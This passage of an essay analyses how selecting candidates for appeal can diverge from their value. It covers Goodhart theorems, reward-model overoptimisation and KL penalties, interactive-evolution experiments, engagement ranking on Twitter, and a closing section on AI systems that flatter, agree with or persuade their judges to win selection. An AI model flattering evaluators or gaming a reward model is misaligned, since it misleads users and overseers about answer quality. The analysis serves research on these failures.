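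When V and S are independent, ten rounds at the smaller mutation size raise value by about 2.3. If the correlation then falls to −0.8, the next ten rounds undo the whole gain, even though the residents pick in the same way throughout.

People often describe this sort of reversal with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Read literally, that is too strong. In the row of the table where V and S are independent, appeal is an equally poor measure of value before and after selection, yet value keeps rising. The law needs a further condition, and several theorems provide one.

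Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, derive the reversal from scarcity. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine pursues a proxy objective that depends on only some of them. Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising income, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of the content and the health of the community. Utility is the sum of the four scores, and limited space and attention keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy includes only income and engagement.

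Suppose income and engagement start at 1 each and variety and health at 7 each, so that the squares add up to 100 and utility is 16. As the machine moves resources to the first two, utility rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, and then falls. If no score can go below zero, the machine ends with about 7.07 each for income and engagement and zero for the others. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1, even while utility is falling.

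Their general theorem says that, under certain conditions, pursuing any fixed and incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below whatever level one cares to name. The conditions are fairly demanding:

- Utility rises with every attribute, and so does the use of some limited resource.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes and ignores at least one.
- The machine pushes the proxy all the way to its upper limit, or up without end if there is none.
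- Going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to each attribute, together with a real resource cost for each, are enough to ensure this.
- At least one ignored attribute can fall very low.

The third condition is the least likely to hold for a town that breeds bridges for a month, because thirty screens of sixteen bridges come nowhere near the most appealing bridge possible. The fifth fails for wallpaper because an ignored attribute can only get so bad. People can also stop a search before further selection lowers utility. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that discuss limiting optimisation power as a remedy for faulty objectives. But to stop at 20 in the example, somebody has to measure utility, because the proxy improves at every later step.

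The theorem concerns a fixed objective, but people in an interactive search choose afresh each round, so their objective can change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend interaction. They prove that a person who keeps updating the proxy can secure steady improvement if she always includes the attributes that matter most at the moment, the machine changes the world slowly, and it never destroys resources needlessly. Without that last condition, the best worst-case policy is to switch the machine off at once. The footbridge residents could meet the condition about attributes only if they noticed that steadiness had become the pressing problem. They can't see sway, so they will keep choosing slender designs, and for the purposes of the theorem their choices each evening amount to one fixed proxy.

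Even a small error in the objective can do serious harm when candidates act over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a world in which an agent can reach a goal worth a large reward M, or stay at a stepping stone on the way. Reaching the goal sends the agent back to an ordinary state for a very long time, so pursuing the goal earns a low average reward per step. If the proxy assigns just M/20 to the stepping stone, an agent that maximises average proxy reward stays there permanently. The theorem covers only this constructed world, with a large M and a very slow return from the ordinary state, so it shows that severe harm is possible but not how common it is. It is easy to imagine someone making the same mistake by rewarding a robot for looking as if it is about to lift the box.

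### What happens at the extremes

Besides scarcity, rare candidates with unusually high appeal can spoil a long search. If one candidate in 1,000 has an extra 20 points of appeal regardless of its value, a screen of 15 candidates will include one about 1.5% of the time. When a reward model scores 1,000 candidates per search, 63% of searches will include at least one, and such a candidate will win whatever its value.

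Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this problem in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as U = V + X, where X is the error (2S on our screen), and ask what value to expect among candidates scoring above a threshold t as t rises. The answer depends on the tails of the distributions of V and X, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A heavy-tailed distribution's tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so enormous values, though rare, are more likely than they would be with an exponential tail.

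If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, is independent of value, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, then the expected value of the top scorers returns to the average of the whole population. The highest scores come almost entirely from extreme errors, which carry no information about V. This result is called catastrophic Goodhart, although expected value does not fall below what it would have been without selection. A search that had been making progress would still lose everything it had gained.

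The result reverses when the error has light tails. If the error is independent of value and its tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and if value has a finite mean and no upper limit, expected value grows without bound as the threshold rises. The normal distribution meets these conditions, so enlarging our screen with ρ = 0 would keep yielding better candidates, although more and more slowly.

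Developers who train AI systems on a reward model usually add a penalty for drifting from the system's original behaviour. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty also fails when scores are heavy-tailed, this time without assuming independence. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. A score over 10,000 then has a chance of one in a trillion. A system that raises this to one in a thousand lifts its average score by about 15, at a divergence of only about 0.02. By favouring even higher and rarer scores, a system can reach any average score with arbitrarily little drift. If value is light-tailed, such a small drift can hardly change it.

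Experiments can test whether real scores have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on 30,000 strings of random text, and the larger one also on 16,000 passages written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous case with random text, which suggests that the errors have light tails. However, these were small models of their time, and the search did not cover every possible string. If errors are light-tailed and independent of value, value should keep rising as a system optimises harder against a reward model, but researchers have measured it falling. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of value.

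The paper gives an example of how much independence matters. Let V be standard normal. Candidates of middling value, between −1 and 1, have an error that is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others have no error. The score is then right on average at every level of value, and its tails are light. Yet the very top scorers are nearly all middling candidates with lucky errors. They outnumber excellent candidates there because a large error is far more common than an equally large V. The paper gives their expected value in the limit as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, the top of the middling band, since a candidate with V = 1 needs slightly less luck than one with V = 0. Either way, selecting harder eventually stops raising value.

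## What people have selected for in interactive evolution

Whether selection on appeal helps or harms depends on what attracts people, and only experiments can show that. Several research groups have opened an interactive search to the public and published the results. These results show fairly well what people choose, but much less about whether they still endorse their choices later, because nearly all the data are immediate ratings, votes and clicks.

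### Music bred by listeners

DarwinTunes, the music search that MacCallum and colleagues ran on a public website, kept a population of 100 eight-second loops. The researchers used simple computer-generated tones because ready-made piano, guitar or drum sounds might have carried cultural or emotional associations. According to New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct*, they mated two random founders, nicknamed Adam and Eve, and let the descendants breed for 100 generations without human choice.

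Listeners then began rating the loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!", without seeing anyone else's ratings. Once 20 loops had ratings, the program paired up the best ten, gave each pair four offspring and deleted all 20 rated loops. Half of the rated loops reproduced, so selection was gentler than in Sims's image system.

By the time the DarwinTunes paper came out, 6,931 listeners had given 85,533 ratings over 2,513 generations. Listeners gave about 12 ratings each on average, which amounts to 100 seconds of music. Each generation received about 34 ratings, so on average fewer than two ratings decided whether a loop would have descendants. A single rating is therefore very weak evidence, and the useful evidence is the combined effect of thousands of them.

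The loops improved by the listeners' standards. After the evolution had run, the researchers drew 2,000 loops at random from the roughly 50,000 produced and asked listeners to rate them in a separate experiment. The raters did not know which generation a loop came from, according to Imperial College London's press release *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012). Average ratings rose quickly over the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off. These ratings are better evidence of improvement than the original ones, because listeners during the evolution heard loops only alongside others from the same generation and might have become harder to please as the music improved.

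This second experiment also partly tests whether people stand by the results, since it shows that listeners' liking for the later loops extended beyond the moment of selection. But the listeners answered the same question about the same eight seconds of sound, and the researchers compared generations rather than each listener's first and second opinions. If one listener had stopped liking a loop and another had started to like it, the average would have stayed the same.

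Armand Leroi, one of the DarwinTunes researchers, said in Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* that the team had played the tunes at small parties. He called them danceable but said that "you don't want to listen to them all night". The remark was casual, but a rating of an eight-second loop can't measure whether people would want to keep listening for hours.

The researchers also used software to measure the clarity of the loops' chords and the complexity of their rhythms. Both rose over the same 500 to 600 generations. By generation 100 they were already much higher than in populations bred without human choice, so the program was not producing clear chords by itself. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a later paper on cultural evolution, observes that the loops moved towards what people commonly find pleasing in Western pop, and infers that listeners chose on aesthetic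 grounds rather than at random. However, the two features account for only a small part of a loop's appeal, and the experiment does not explain the rest. Leroi also suspected that the site had attracted "little ravers" who bred the music they already liked, in which case other visitors might have bred something else.

The researchers estimated which combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity would be the most appealing, and found that the loops had stopped improving before they reached it. They attributed this mostly to unfaithful copying. MacCallum explained to New Atlas that the program mixed the parents' musical parts at random, so a loop could inherit two basslines, or two tunes, instead of one of each. As the music became more complex, there were more good combinations for this mixing to break up. The team later changed the website to mix parts of the same kind.

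Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, objected that DarwinTunes exaggerates the importance of selection. Changes between generations in DarwinTunes are all random, whereas people who pass on a song also alter it to suit themselves. The paper cited experiments in which people learned an artificial language and passed it on. The languages acquired basic properties of real ones although nobody was selecting among them.

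This is a good objection to treating DarwinTunes as a model of musical history. It barely weakens the evidence about listeners' taste, because random changes would not have made the chords clearer without the ratings. But it means a pleasing feature in the output of some other search may not have come from anyone's picks. To find out, we need to know what the same program produces when nobody picks.

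### Simpler melodies and more varied rhythms

*µTunes* (Sidorov, Hawkins and colleagues, 2014) compared human choices with coin tosses as a way to evolve single-line melodies of up to four bars. The first run started from 100 random melodies whose notes were all the same length. Visitors to a website played two melodies and chose the one they preferred. The program estimated a ranking from these choices, bred from the top 20% and replaced the bottom 20%. About 7,000 choices produced 45 generations. The second run started from the same melodies but used coin tosses instead of visitors' choices.

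Compared with the coin-toss run, the visitors' melodies became simpler, as measured by entropy, which is low when a few intervals (steps in pitch from one note to the next) make up most of a melody. They also changed direction less often and repeated the same interval more. Consonant intervals became more common, and the augmented fourth, which sounds harsh, became rarer.

The rhythms became more varied instead. This also happened in the coin-toss run, because of a defect in how the program cut and joined melodies, but the visitors' choices increased the variety further. Rhythms also became more complex under selection in DarwinTunes, although the two teams measured rhythm differently.

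The comparison with coin tosses separates the effect of people's choices from the effect of copying, which solves the problem that Nettle's simulated singers raised. The program copied melodies the same way in both runs, so the visitors' choices probably caused the difference. But there was only one run of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The paper also describes the evolved melodies as closer to Western classical music than to English folk music. This claim has little support, since the correlations it gives, 0.053 and 0.050, are near zero and almost equal.

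Sidorov and colleagues connect the simpler melodies to an existing hypothesis that people find simplicity in art appealing. Simple melodies may also win because they are easier to take in at first hearing, which helps when someone must choose between two unfamiliar ones. That advantage could fade with repeated listening. The researchers could have tested this by playing the winners and losers to the same visitors ten times and asking them again, but they report no such check.

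### Faces, eyes and aliens

Visitors to Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, chose one to 14 of the 15 images on a screen, and the program bred the next screen from them. When users liked a result, they published it, and anyone else could then evolve it further, which the site called branching. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that in the site's first three years, users made over 155,000 selections and published about 7,500 images. The site aimed to accumulate images that each interested at least one user, so an image could succeed without wide approval.

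The ten most common tags that users gave their images were "Face", "Eye", "Alien", "Creature", "Fish", "Bird", "Cool Pattern", "Dog", "Animal" and "Ghost". All but "Cool Pattern" name a being or part of one. The program had some influence on this, because it draws images with mathematical functions that tend to produce symmetry and repetition, and symmetry makes a face easier to reach. But when the researchers replaced users' choices with random ones for similar numbers of generations, the resulting images had patterns but did not look like anything familiar, so users must have been picking candidates that looked like something.

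The tags are a rough guide to how much they did so. Only 14.2% of the images had any of the ten tags. The site also suggested existing tags while a user typed, which probably made the common ones more common. And a tag describes what an image looks like, which is not necessarily why its breeder liked it; a user might have published an image of a fish for its colours.

Other users' ratings of an image had almost nothing to do with how long people had bred it. Among images with at least one rating, the average rating had a correlation of only 0.088 with the number of generations behind the image, so generations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The size of the network that drew the image predicted ratings only slightly better, with correlations of 0.12 for the number of nodes and 0.11 for the number of connections. In a sample of images from July 2009, the number of users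 who branched an image within the following year was also unrelated to its generations (a correlation of −0.02). Branching might be a better sign of interest than rating because it takes more effort.

These numbers may not really conflict with DarwinTunes, where more generations meant higher ratings for several hundred generations. Published images had only 1.37 ratings each on average, which makes their average ratings noisy and pushes any correlation towards zero. The comparison also leaves out failures, because every published image had satisfied the person who bred it. Most importantly, DarwinTunes pushed one population towards what its listeners liked in common, while each Picbreeder user followed their own taste. Secretan and colleagues add that long development need not make art more popular, since people appreciate the Mona Lisa at least as much as more recent work.

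Ratings were also an unreliable guide to which images would have highly rated descendants. Picbreeder counted an image as top-rated if it had at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more, and 763 images qualified. These images averaged 0.37 top-rated children each, compared with 0.09 for all images. But together they had only about 280 top-rated children (0.37 × 763), so most top-rated images did not have a top-rated parent. If the site had discarded every image outside the category, it would have lost the parents of many images that people later rated highly. Some of those parents may have been well liked, since an image with only two ratings could not qualify, however high they were.

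A few enthusiasts did much of the selecting. The ten users who published the most images, about 2% of registered users, produced over half of the top-rated ones, and one user published more than 2,500. Most visitors only looked at the pictures, so the catalogue largely reflects the taste of a few people who enjoyed breeding them.

Publishing an image is stronger evidence of endorsement than picking one from a screen. A user who published had judged the image worth showing to others, and the site's statistics did not include abandoned attempts. Users who switched on the advanced controls could also reject a whole screen or return to an earlier generation, so they did not have to pick something they disliked. But users still decided to publish at the end of a session, often after many rounds of the same search. The statistics don't show whether they would have made the same choice a month later.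 Other people's ratings don't show this either, because they measure the image's appeal to someone else.

Some other searches pool many people's votes. In Electric Sheep, a screen saver that displays fractal animations, users vote for the ones they like. Secretan and colleagues argue that pooling can produce images that please nobody in particular, because people with opposite tastes cancel each other out. They also describe the Living Image Project, which let each person cast up to 25 votes a day for pictures and bred a new generation after every 300 votes. In 14 months, 8,346 votes produced 25 generations, which is good evidence that pooling can be slow. Pooling can also succeed. DarwinTunes pooled its ratings, bred a new generation after about 34 of them, and produced loops that listeners liked better than its early ones.

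### Following whatever looks interesting

Picking what looks interesting can be a good way to search, even if people would not endorse each pick. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) shows a Picbreeder line of descent that leads from a face to an eye, then to a frog, and finally to a car. Someone who wanted a car from the start would have had no reason to pick the face. The people who bred these images only had to find each one interesting enough to continue from it.

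A search with a fixed goal can miss such routes. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley gave an evolutionary program existing Picbreeder images as targets, and it failed to find them. Earle and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that evolution towards a single objective fails even when researchers already know which image they want. An early ancestor may look nothing like the target, so a program that keeps only the closest matches will discard it. In their 2014 experiment, Woolley and Stanley had people guide a search through a maze by picking whatever looked interesting, and found that this human input made novelty search more efficient. The maze is a useful case because people's taste doesn't affect whether a given solution gets through it.

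The evidence for a special human ability is weaker than it may seem. Earle and colleagues note that a program does better if it also searches for variety. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its error, works well on the same pictures if somebody fixes the network's structure in advance. The targets were also images that people had already reached by picking, which gives picking an advantage. A fairer test would include pictures that Picbreeder's users had never found.

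The difficulty of reaching an image is also not a measure of its value. The car would have been just as hard to find if nobody had liked it. The face was a good choice for anyone who wanted to see where it led, whether or not it was worth keeping as a picture. An operator can therefore let people pick the images that attract them while they explore, then judge the results by another standard.

### Language models as choosers

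Earle and colleagues also rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing its users with vision-language models, AI systems that handle both images and text. In each session, a model looked at 100 images from a shared archive and either chose one to continue or started from scratch. It then selected from screens of 15 images for 20 generations and published one image with a title. The researchers fixed the session length because the models otherwise published quickly and stopped. Separate copies of the model, with no memory of earlier choices, rated the archive. The researchers did six runs of each version, with 2,000 sessions per run, mainly using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

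The model repeatedly picked the same forms. Archives from its standard version were very likely to contain dozens of slight variations on one form, such as a fox or a fishbone. When the model could see its previous ten steps, several runs filled up with soda cans seen from above. It also branched from the same few images much more often than people had.

The researchers compared the archives on four measures. The first is how well an archive covers 1,824 everyday objects. The second is how different the images look from one another, and the third is how different their captions are in meaning. The fourth, tree balance, is lower when a few images have most of the descendants.

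| Who chose | Objects covered | Visual variety | Variety of meaning | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, standard version | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, 25% of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| People on Picbreeder | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

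The standard version produced more recognisable objects than random choice did, but hardly any more variety. Replacing a quarter of its selection steps with random ones increased the variety without making the objects less recognisable on this measure, but replacing more than a quarter did make them less recognisable. A few random picks can help a search whose chooser has narrow taste.

To imitate a crowd, the researchers had another language model write 1,000 personality traits and gave one to the choosing model at the start of each session. With only ten traits, each personality tended to stay in its own part of the archive. One that was "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay" published a long series of nearly identical reddish squares. With all 1,000, each personality was less likely to be offered its own earlier images and had to start from those made under other personalities.

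The archives from 1,000 personalities had more variety of meaning than the human one. But between 10% and 20% of their images were busy, psychedelic patterns that the researchers could not interpret. The researchers compared these to adversarial images, which get a confident response from a model without depicting anything a person would recognise. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the captions used to measure variety of meaning and was also the standard chooser, so an image that misled it during selection could mislead it again during scoring. A high score is poor evidence of quality when the same model selects and evaluates the candidates.

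The models repeated themselves even though they also had to give a reason of one or two sentences for each decision. Earle and colleagues treat these reasons with caution because the models sometimes confused the positions of images or misdescribed their contents. The separate ratings were a kind of second opinion, but they came from a model with the same tendencies. The researchers themselves judged people's images to be more evocative, and they recommend studies in which people judge the archives.

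Part of the gap between people and the model may come from the number of choosers. Hundreds of people built the human archive, and giving the model many personalities brought the variety of its archives closer to that of the human one. Individual people can be repetitive too. One prolific Picbreeder user, BurnedDirt, kept returning to plain shapes and patterns of straight lines. Researchers could test whether the model's taste is unusually narrow by comparing its 2,000 images with 2,000 by the single Picbreeder user who published more than 2,500.

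## How the screen, the time and other people's choices affect what wins

The designer of a search decides what to display about each candidate, how to word the question, and whether people can see one another's picks. Each of these decisions can change which candidates people pick, and therefore which ones leave descendants, even if the candidates and people's tastes stay the same.

### What the screen shows

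The woman choosing a warehouse robot judged the robots by their grace because the clips showed little else. But showing people more information doesn't always help. For *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight engineers and graduate students about program evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites computer programs and an automatic test scores each version. Each participant explored a finished run of 50 programs in the web interface of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program evolution system. They felt overwhelmed by the code, scores and statistics, and could not work out what they cared about most: which strategies the programs were using, which were promising and how the search was progressing.

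Some of the missing information was on the screen, in the language model's descriptions of the idea behind each change, but these were easy to overlook. Two participants who found them said they were the most helpful information there. One of the researchers, who had used ShinkaEvolve a lot, routinely pasted code into ChatGPT to ask what the idea behind it was.

The team's own interface, EvoMaestro, makes these descriptions prominent and groups programs by the reasoning behind them. Users can also suggest a change, merge two programs, or prevent one from having descendants. Twelve people tried both interfaces and rated EvoMaestro 6.20 out of 7 on average for understandability, against 4.65 for ShinkaEvolve. Three of the twelve had taken part in the interviews that shaped EvoMaestro's design. The study measured how well people felt they understood the search, not how good the resulting programs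 were.

The researcher who had relied on ChatGPT also spent about 16 hours over a week using EvoMaestro to evolve a program that routes network traffic. He noticed that the best programs finished within 20 seconds although the rules allowed 50. He suggested searching until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. He could not have learned about the unused time from the score alone. But there was no run without him for comparison, so the automatic search might have found the same improvement.

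Highlighting some candidates can also steer a search. By default, EvoMaestro flags programs that score at least 15% better than their parent. The flags don't affect the automatic selection, but people who look at flagged programs first will probably suggest changes to them and merge them. A program that tries a new idea and scores slightly worse gets no flag, although it might have led to something valuable, as the face in Picbreeder led to a car. Two of the interviewees wanted the interface to highlight novel programs too, and EvoMaestro lets users change the rule for flagging.

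So publishing the engineer's figures for the footbridge may not be enough, because residents also have to notice and understand them. A sway rating printed under each picture could help residents more than a full report behind a link.

### Familiar and easy candidates

In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that the more often people saw unfamiliar words and symbols, the more they liked them. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman proposed in 2004 that people find things more beautiful when they can perceive and understand them easily. Repetition, symmetry and strong contrast all make this easier.

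Both ideas matter for interactive evolution because each screen shows the offspring of earlier picks. By the twentieth round, a user has seen nineteen screens of a candidate's relatives and may like the candidate partly because it looks familiar. Zajonc's participants saw the same items repeatedly, not related pictures that changed a little each time, so we can't use his result to estimate how strong this effect would be. Repetition can also bore people, which would make them prefer whatever looks different. An operator can test for these effects by showing late candidates to people who haven't seen the ancestors.

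Candidates that are easy to understand would have an advantage from the first screen. This might help to explain why visitors to µTunes bred simpler melodies, and why a dull but sturdy bridge could lose to one with a bold outline. Being easy to take in may be part of a decorative candidate's value, but it does not make a bridge safer.

### How the question is put

The way a question is asked limits how much information the answer can provide. Each pick from Sims's 16 screens gave at most four bits, whereas a complete ranking of the 16 could have given about 44. But people may not have a complete ranking in mind, and a program that requires one will record differences they don't feel.

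Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six ways of asking, in a study they wrote up in 2022. Their 360 participants either shortened news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. In each round, a program showed one or more versions, collected a judgement, and used it to choose the settings for the next round. After four exploratory rounds, people could stop whenever they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds. Thirty people used each of these interfaces for each task:

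- one version, which they rated with a slider
- two versions, between which they could choose or declare a tie
- several versions, each with its own slider
- several versions to rank, without ties
- several versions to rank, with ties allowed
- several versions to place on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent", with ties allowed, so that people could also show how far apart the versions were

All six also had an "I don't know" option.

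Rating one version at a time did worst, taking more rounds and more time per version than comparing two versions or rating several side by side. One reason may be that people find it hard to use a scale consistently. Someone who gives a photograph 70 in the second round has to remember in the tenth what 70 meant. Screens with several versions took longer than pairs, but not significantly longer per version.

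In the text task, people who had to rank without ties chose "I don't know" more often than people who could rank with ties. Some of them probably thought two versions were equally good and had no other way to report it. People declared the most ties on the labelled scale, though a screen with several versions also gives them more chances to do so, since four versions make six pairs.

Letting people answer "tie" or "I don't know" is more useful if the program can learn from those answers. The ranking programs discarded them because their method could not use them. This at least stopped the programs from treating a forced guess as a preference. A program that could use a tie might stop exploring small differences in a region where people can't tell the versions apart.

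Ou and colleagues recommend the labelled scale, calling it the best of the six interfaces for steering the program in both tasks. Their statistics support this for photographs, where the scale led to higher ratings, or higher estimates of how much people liked the versions, than each of the others. For text, the scale did no better than either kind of ranking, and comparing two versions led to a higher estimate than the scale did. The programs produced these estimates themselves and did not all use the same method, so the estimates are an imperfect basis for comparing interfaces.

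People's own reports differed. In the photograph task, people who used the labelled scale rated their feedback as clearer than people who compared pairs did, by about 14 points out of 100. But they were no more satisfied with the finished photographs than users of any other interface that showed several versions at once. Like the DarwinTunes ratings, these were immediate reactions.

### Seeing what other people picked

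A candidate can also win because people see that others have picked it. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, measured this effect in an online experiment often called Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, so the researchers could compare eight runs of the same competition.

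They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the group without counts. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top.

In every world where listeners saw download counts, downloads were more unequal than in the group without counts, with popular songs taking a larger share and unpopular ones a smaller share. Songs' shares also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Salganik and colleagues used a song's share in that group as a measure of its quality. The best songs by this measure never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

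The songs appeared in a random grid in the first run, so their position on the screen can't have caused the effects. Both effects were larger in the second run, but we can't attribute the whole increase to the download counts, because the popular songs had also moved to the top and the proportion of female participants had risen from 36% to 74%. A later version of the experiment, with 2,930 people who differed considerably in background and taste, gave results similar to the original ones.

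At least half of the participants listened to no more than one song. The counts may therefore have worked largely by influencing which song people tried, even if they did not change how much people liked a song once it was playing. An interactive search that puts popular candidates first could have the same effect, because people can't pick a candidate they never reach.

When people follow earlier choices, one song can gain a large lead over another by chance, even if the two are equally good. Suppose two such songs start with one download each, and each of 100 listeners downloads one of them with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. Every division of the 100 new downloads is then equally likely, so 100 to 0 is as likely as 50 to 50. One song gets at least 70 of them in about 61% of cases. If the listeners chose independently, with even chances, this would happen in fewer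 than one in 10,000 cases. Real listeners hear the songs and don't copy earlier choices this closely.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers made unpopular songs appear popular and popular songs appear unpopular in a similar online market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

"Quality" in Music Lab still means appeal in our sense, measured without social influence. Songs with higher ratings were more likely to be downloaded by people who heard them (a correlation of 0.87), but people rated a song and decided whether to download it in the same sitting. The experiment shows that success can be a poor guide even to what people would have picked on their own.

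Early luck probably has worse consequences in a search that breeds its candidates. Songs in Music Lab stayed on the list, so one with an unlucky start could recover, but a bridge that loses on the first evening leaves no descendants. A page of top-rated candidates, like Picbreeder's, also shows early favourites to more people, which gives them more chances to become parents.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

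Even people who can't see anyone else's choices may not choose as they would wish to. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a person as two selves who share choices such as whether to watch another video. The impulsive self reacts at once. With probability p, an item appeals to it and the person automatically continues to the next item. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness", after foods such as crisps that people keep eating.

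The reflective self has a limited appetite. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. While it does, each item gives it an average value v at a cost W, which is what the person could have gained by doing something else. The expected number of items it wants is 1 + q + q² + …, or 1/(1 − q). After that, the person goes on viewing only for as long as the impulsive self keeps reacting, which adds an expected p + p² + …, or p/(1 − p), items that cost W and give nothing. Hence

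expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this and does not start if the expected benefit is negative. For example, if v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, it wants five items on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Expected items viewed | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
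| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the person stays away) |

An operator who measures only viewing sees it rise steadily from 5 items to 14, then suddenly loses the user, whose benefit has been falling throughout. If the operator keeps increasing p for as long as viewing rises, the search reaches 15 items at p = 10/11, where the user gains nothing.

Longer sessions can also benefit the person more. If p is 0 and q rises to 8/9, the person again views nine items on average, but the benefit is 18 instead of 6. Because the session length is the same in both cases, we can't tell from it whether the content held the person's interest or merely kept them from leaving.

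Moreish content isn't always harmful, either. If it is also a little more valuable, so that v is 3 + p, the benefit rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 when p is 0.55, then falls. Maximising the time spent would take the search well past that peak, to sessions of nearly 20 items and a benefit of zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that content can attract the most viewing without being more moreish, but only if it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. A long series of tutorials can do this when one short tutorial would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, choosing whatever people view for longest is close to best for them.

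The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is plausible for someone who regrets an evening of videos, but less so for the woman who loves flamingos and wishes she didn't because she is afraid of the neighbours. The model also assumes that past viewing doesn't change what people want. Its main lesson for interactive search is that implicit selection, which breeds from whatever holds people's attention, can make the candidates more moreish each generation, and the search's records will look the same as if the candidates were becoming more valuable.

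### What people click and what they say they want

Researchers have compared the two on Twitter. In April 2023, its ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited the ranking in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the system would have shown each user, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

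The ranking favoured anger and hostility. Compared with the most recent tweets, the tweets it selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more animosity towards people on the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants also felt worse about the other side after reading the selected tweets. Comparing them with recent tweets from followed accounts is a good way to isolate the ranking, because users who like angry tweets may simply follow angry people. (The ranking may have influenced whom they followed in the first place, so the comparison doesn't remove its influence entirely.)

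People said they wanted the selected tweets only slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted the selected political tweets less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking. For political tweets, a system that learned from engagement moved away from what people said they wanted, even though their behaviour looked like approval.

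Milli and colleagues also tested a timeline based on people's stated wishes. For each participant, they took the roughly twenty tweets and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced it and did not show people more from their own side.

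By contrast, an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement increased how much people saw from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated wishes reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately as well as on impulse. If so, asking people what they want would remove only some biases from a search.

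The Twitter study covers one platform at one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The engagement ranking had already selected about half of the tweets available for the alternative timeline, so people might have wanted civil tweets from the other side if more had been available. Participants also judged quickly whether they wanted each tweet, one after another, with no extra information about whether it was true or fair.

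People who see angry posts succeed in a feed may write more of them, though the feed doesn't breed tweets the way Picbreeder breeds pictures. The most recent tweets would then become angrier too, so an audit that uses them as its baseline would underestimate the ranking's effect.

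## When the candidates can flatter or persuade the chooser

Unlike a tweet or a picture of a footbridge, an AI system can fit its answer to the person judging it and reply when she hesitates. It can praise her question, agree with her opinions, or argue that its answer is correct. Any of these can raise the answer's appeal by changing her judgement, without improving the answer. A search that selects for appeal will favour whatever influences judges most effectively. Selection can produce this behaviour without any intent on the system's part, just as it produced biomorphs that looked like insects.

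### From comparisons to an optimised system

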